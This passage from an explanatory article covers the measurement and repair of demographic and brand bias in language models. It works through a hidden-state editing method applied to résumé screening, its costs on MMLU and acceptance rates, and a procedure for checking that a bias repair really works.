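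2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual amount of variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every hidden state, v, to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, v = (5, 10), the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint is 6. The position of v along the direction is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11, which is 5 past the midpoint. Subtracting 5u gives (2, 6), whose position is 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. The hidden state for a candidate from the other group might start at position 1, and the edit would move it to 6 too. The edit doesn't change the part of the hidden state at right angles to u. The researchers repeated the procedure for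 gender and applied both edits to every token.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the clue to race was a college alumni network, although the directions came from examples with names and explicit labels. Deleting the name from a résumé would leave such clues in place.

The cost varied between models. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and the share of candidates that each model accepted when the prompt included the company details:

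| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Removing bias can't fully explain the rise of 13.5 points in Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. Even if race and gender each had a gap of 12 points, about the largest average in the study, and the edit raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the overall rate would rise by only about 12 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient. MMLU doesn't measure whether the model still picks the better candidate, which an employer could test with pairs of résumés where one is clearly stronger.

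Later work extends the method. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing edits work poorly when different groups should have equal outcomes, and uses reinforcement learning to find better ones, with a setting that controls how much performance to give up. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) finds a direction for popularity in recommender systems that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. It adjusts the edit to each user, so someone who likes blockbusters can still get them. Editing a similar direction for familiar brands might help a language model rank Alder fairly, though it could also remove useful knowledge about Alder's reliability.

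Adding a direction to a model's hidden states can also reveal a bias that ordinary tests miss. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) adds the average difference between two groups, at various layers and strengths, and counts how many credit decisions change. If pushing applicants toward one group changes more decisions than pushing them toward the other, the model may treat the groups differently internally even though its normal decisions look fair. Very strong edits can disrupt any model, so a random direction of the same strength would be a useful control.

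### When the average improves but the bias remains

A repair can seem to work because it reverses the bias on some topics. In an invented example, a shop measures how many percentage points more often its assistant recommends a product under a famous name than under an unknown one. It then adds an instruction to give small brands a chance:

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles | +12 | +11 |
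| Toasters | +8 | +9 |
| Headphones | +11 | −10 |
| Suitcases | +9 | −8 |
| Average | +10 | +0.5 |
| Average size, ignoring direction | 10 | 9.5 |

The average bias has almost disappeared because errors in different product categories cancel out. Famous brands still have an unfair advantage in kettles and toasters, and small brands now have one in headphones and suitcases, so someone buying a suitcase still gets a biased recommendation. Averaging across models can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. Pagan and colleagues found that Claude selected too few posts by women, while the other two models selected slightly too many.

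The average size of the bias reveals the reversal, but chance keeps it above zero even when no topic has a bias. To correct this, the shop can split each topic's answers randomly into two halves, multiply the bias in one half by the bias in the other, and average the products over all topics. Products of chance errors average to zero, while a real bias gives a positive product whatever its direction. If both halves matched the table exactly, the average product would be 102.5 before the repair and 91.5 after it. Taking square roots to return to percentage points gives 10.1 and 9.6, so the instruction reduced the size of the bias very little.

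### A procedure for testing a repair

Before trying repairs, the shop should write down its reference standard, its main measure and the largest bias it will accept. Otherwise, it could choose whichever measure happened to improve. If the limit is 3 points, the whole confidence interval for each important topic should lie between −3 and +3. An estimate of 1 point with an interval from −4 to +6 does not show that the repair worked, even though it is not significantly different from zero.

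The shop should test the repair on different questions from those used to develop it. If it tries 20 instructions that have no effect, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the best one will appear to reduce the bias by about 5.6 points on average, by chance. Measuring only that instruction again, on new questions, removes this overestimate. The new questions should include new wordings, different products and more realistic prompts, because the anti-bias instructions in Karvonen and Marks's study worked on short prompts but failed on detailed ones.

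A test of a repair should run the original and repaired versions on the same questions, along with a placebo, such as an irrelevant sentence for a change to the prompt or a random direction for an edit to hidden states.

Next, the shop should check whether the repair has made the assistant worse at recommending the better kettle when quality differs, or more likely to refuse requests or invent products. It should also measure the effect on groups that the repair did not target. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white, male and female candidates, so their results don't show how the edit affects Asian or older applicants. The shop should set limits on acceptable losses in advance, because a repair that removes a 2-point bias may not be worth a 4-point drop in accuracy.

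A passed test applies only to the version that the shop tested. The shop should keep some questions in reserve and repeat the test whenever the model, system prompt or search system changes. A closed model can change without notice, so the shop also needs to test on a regular schedule. If the shop reduces bias by editing hidden states, it has to recalculate the directions when it switches to a new open-weight model, because the same numbers can represent something different in another model.
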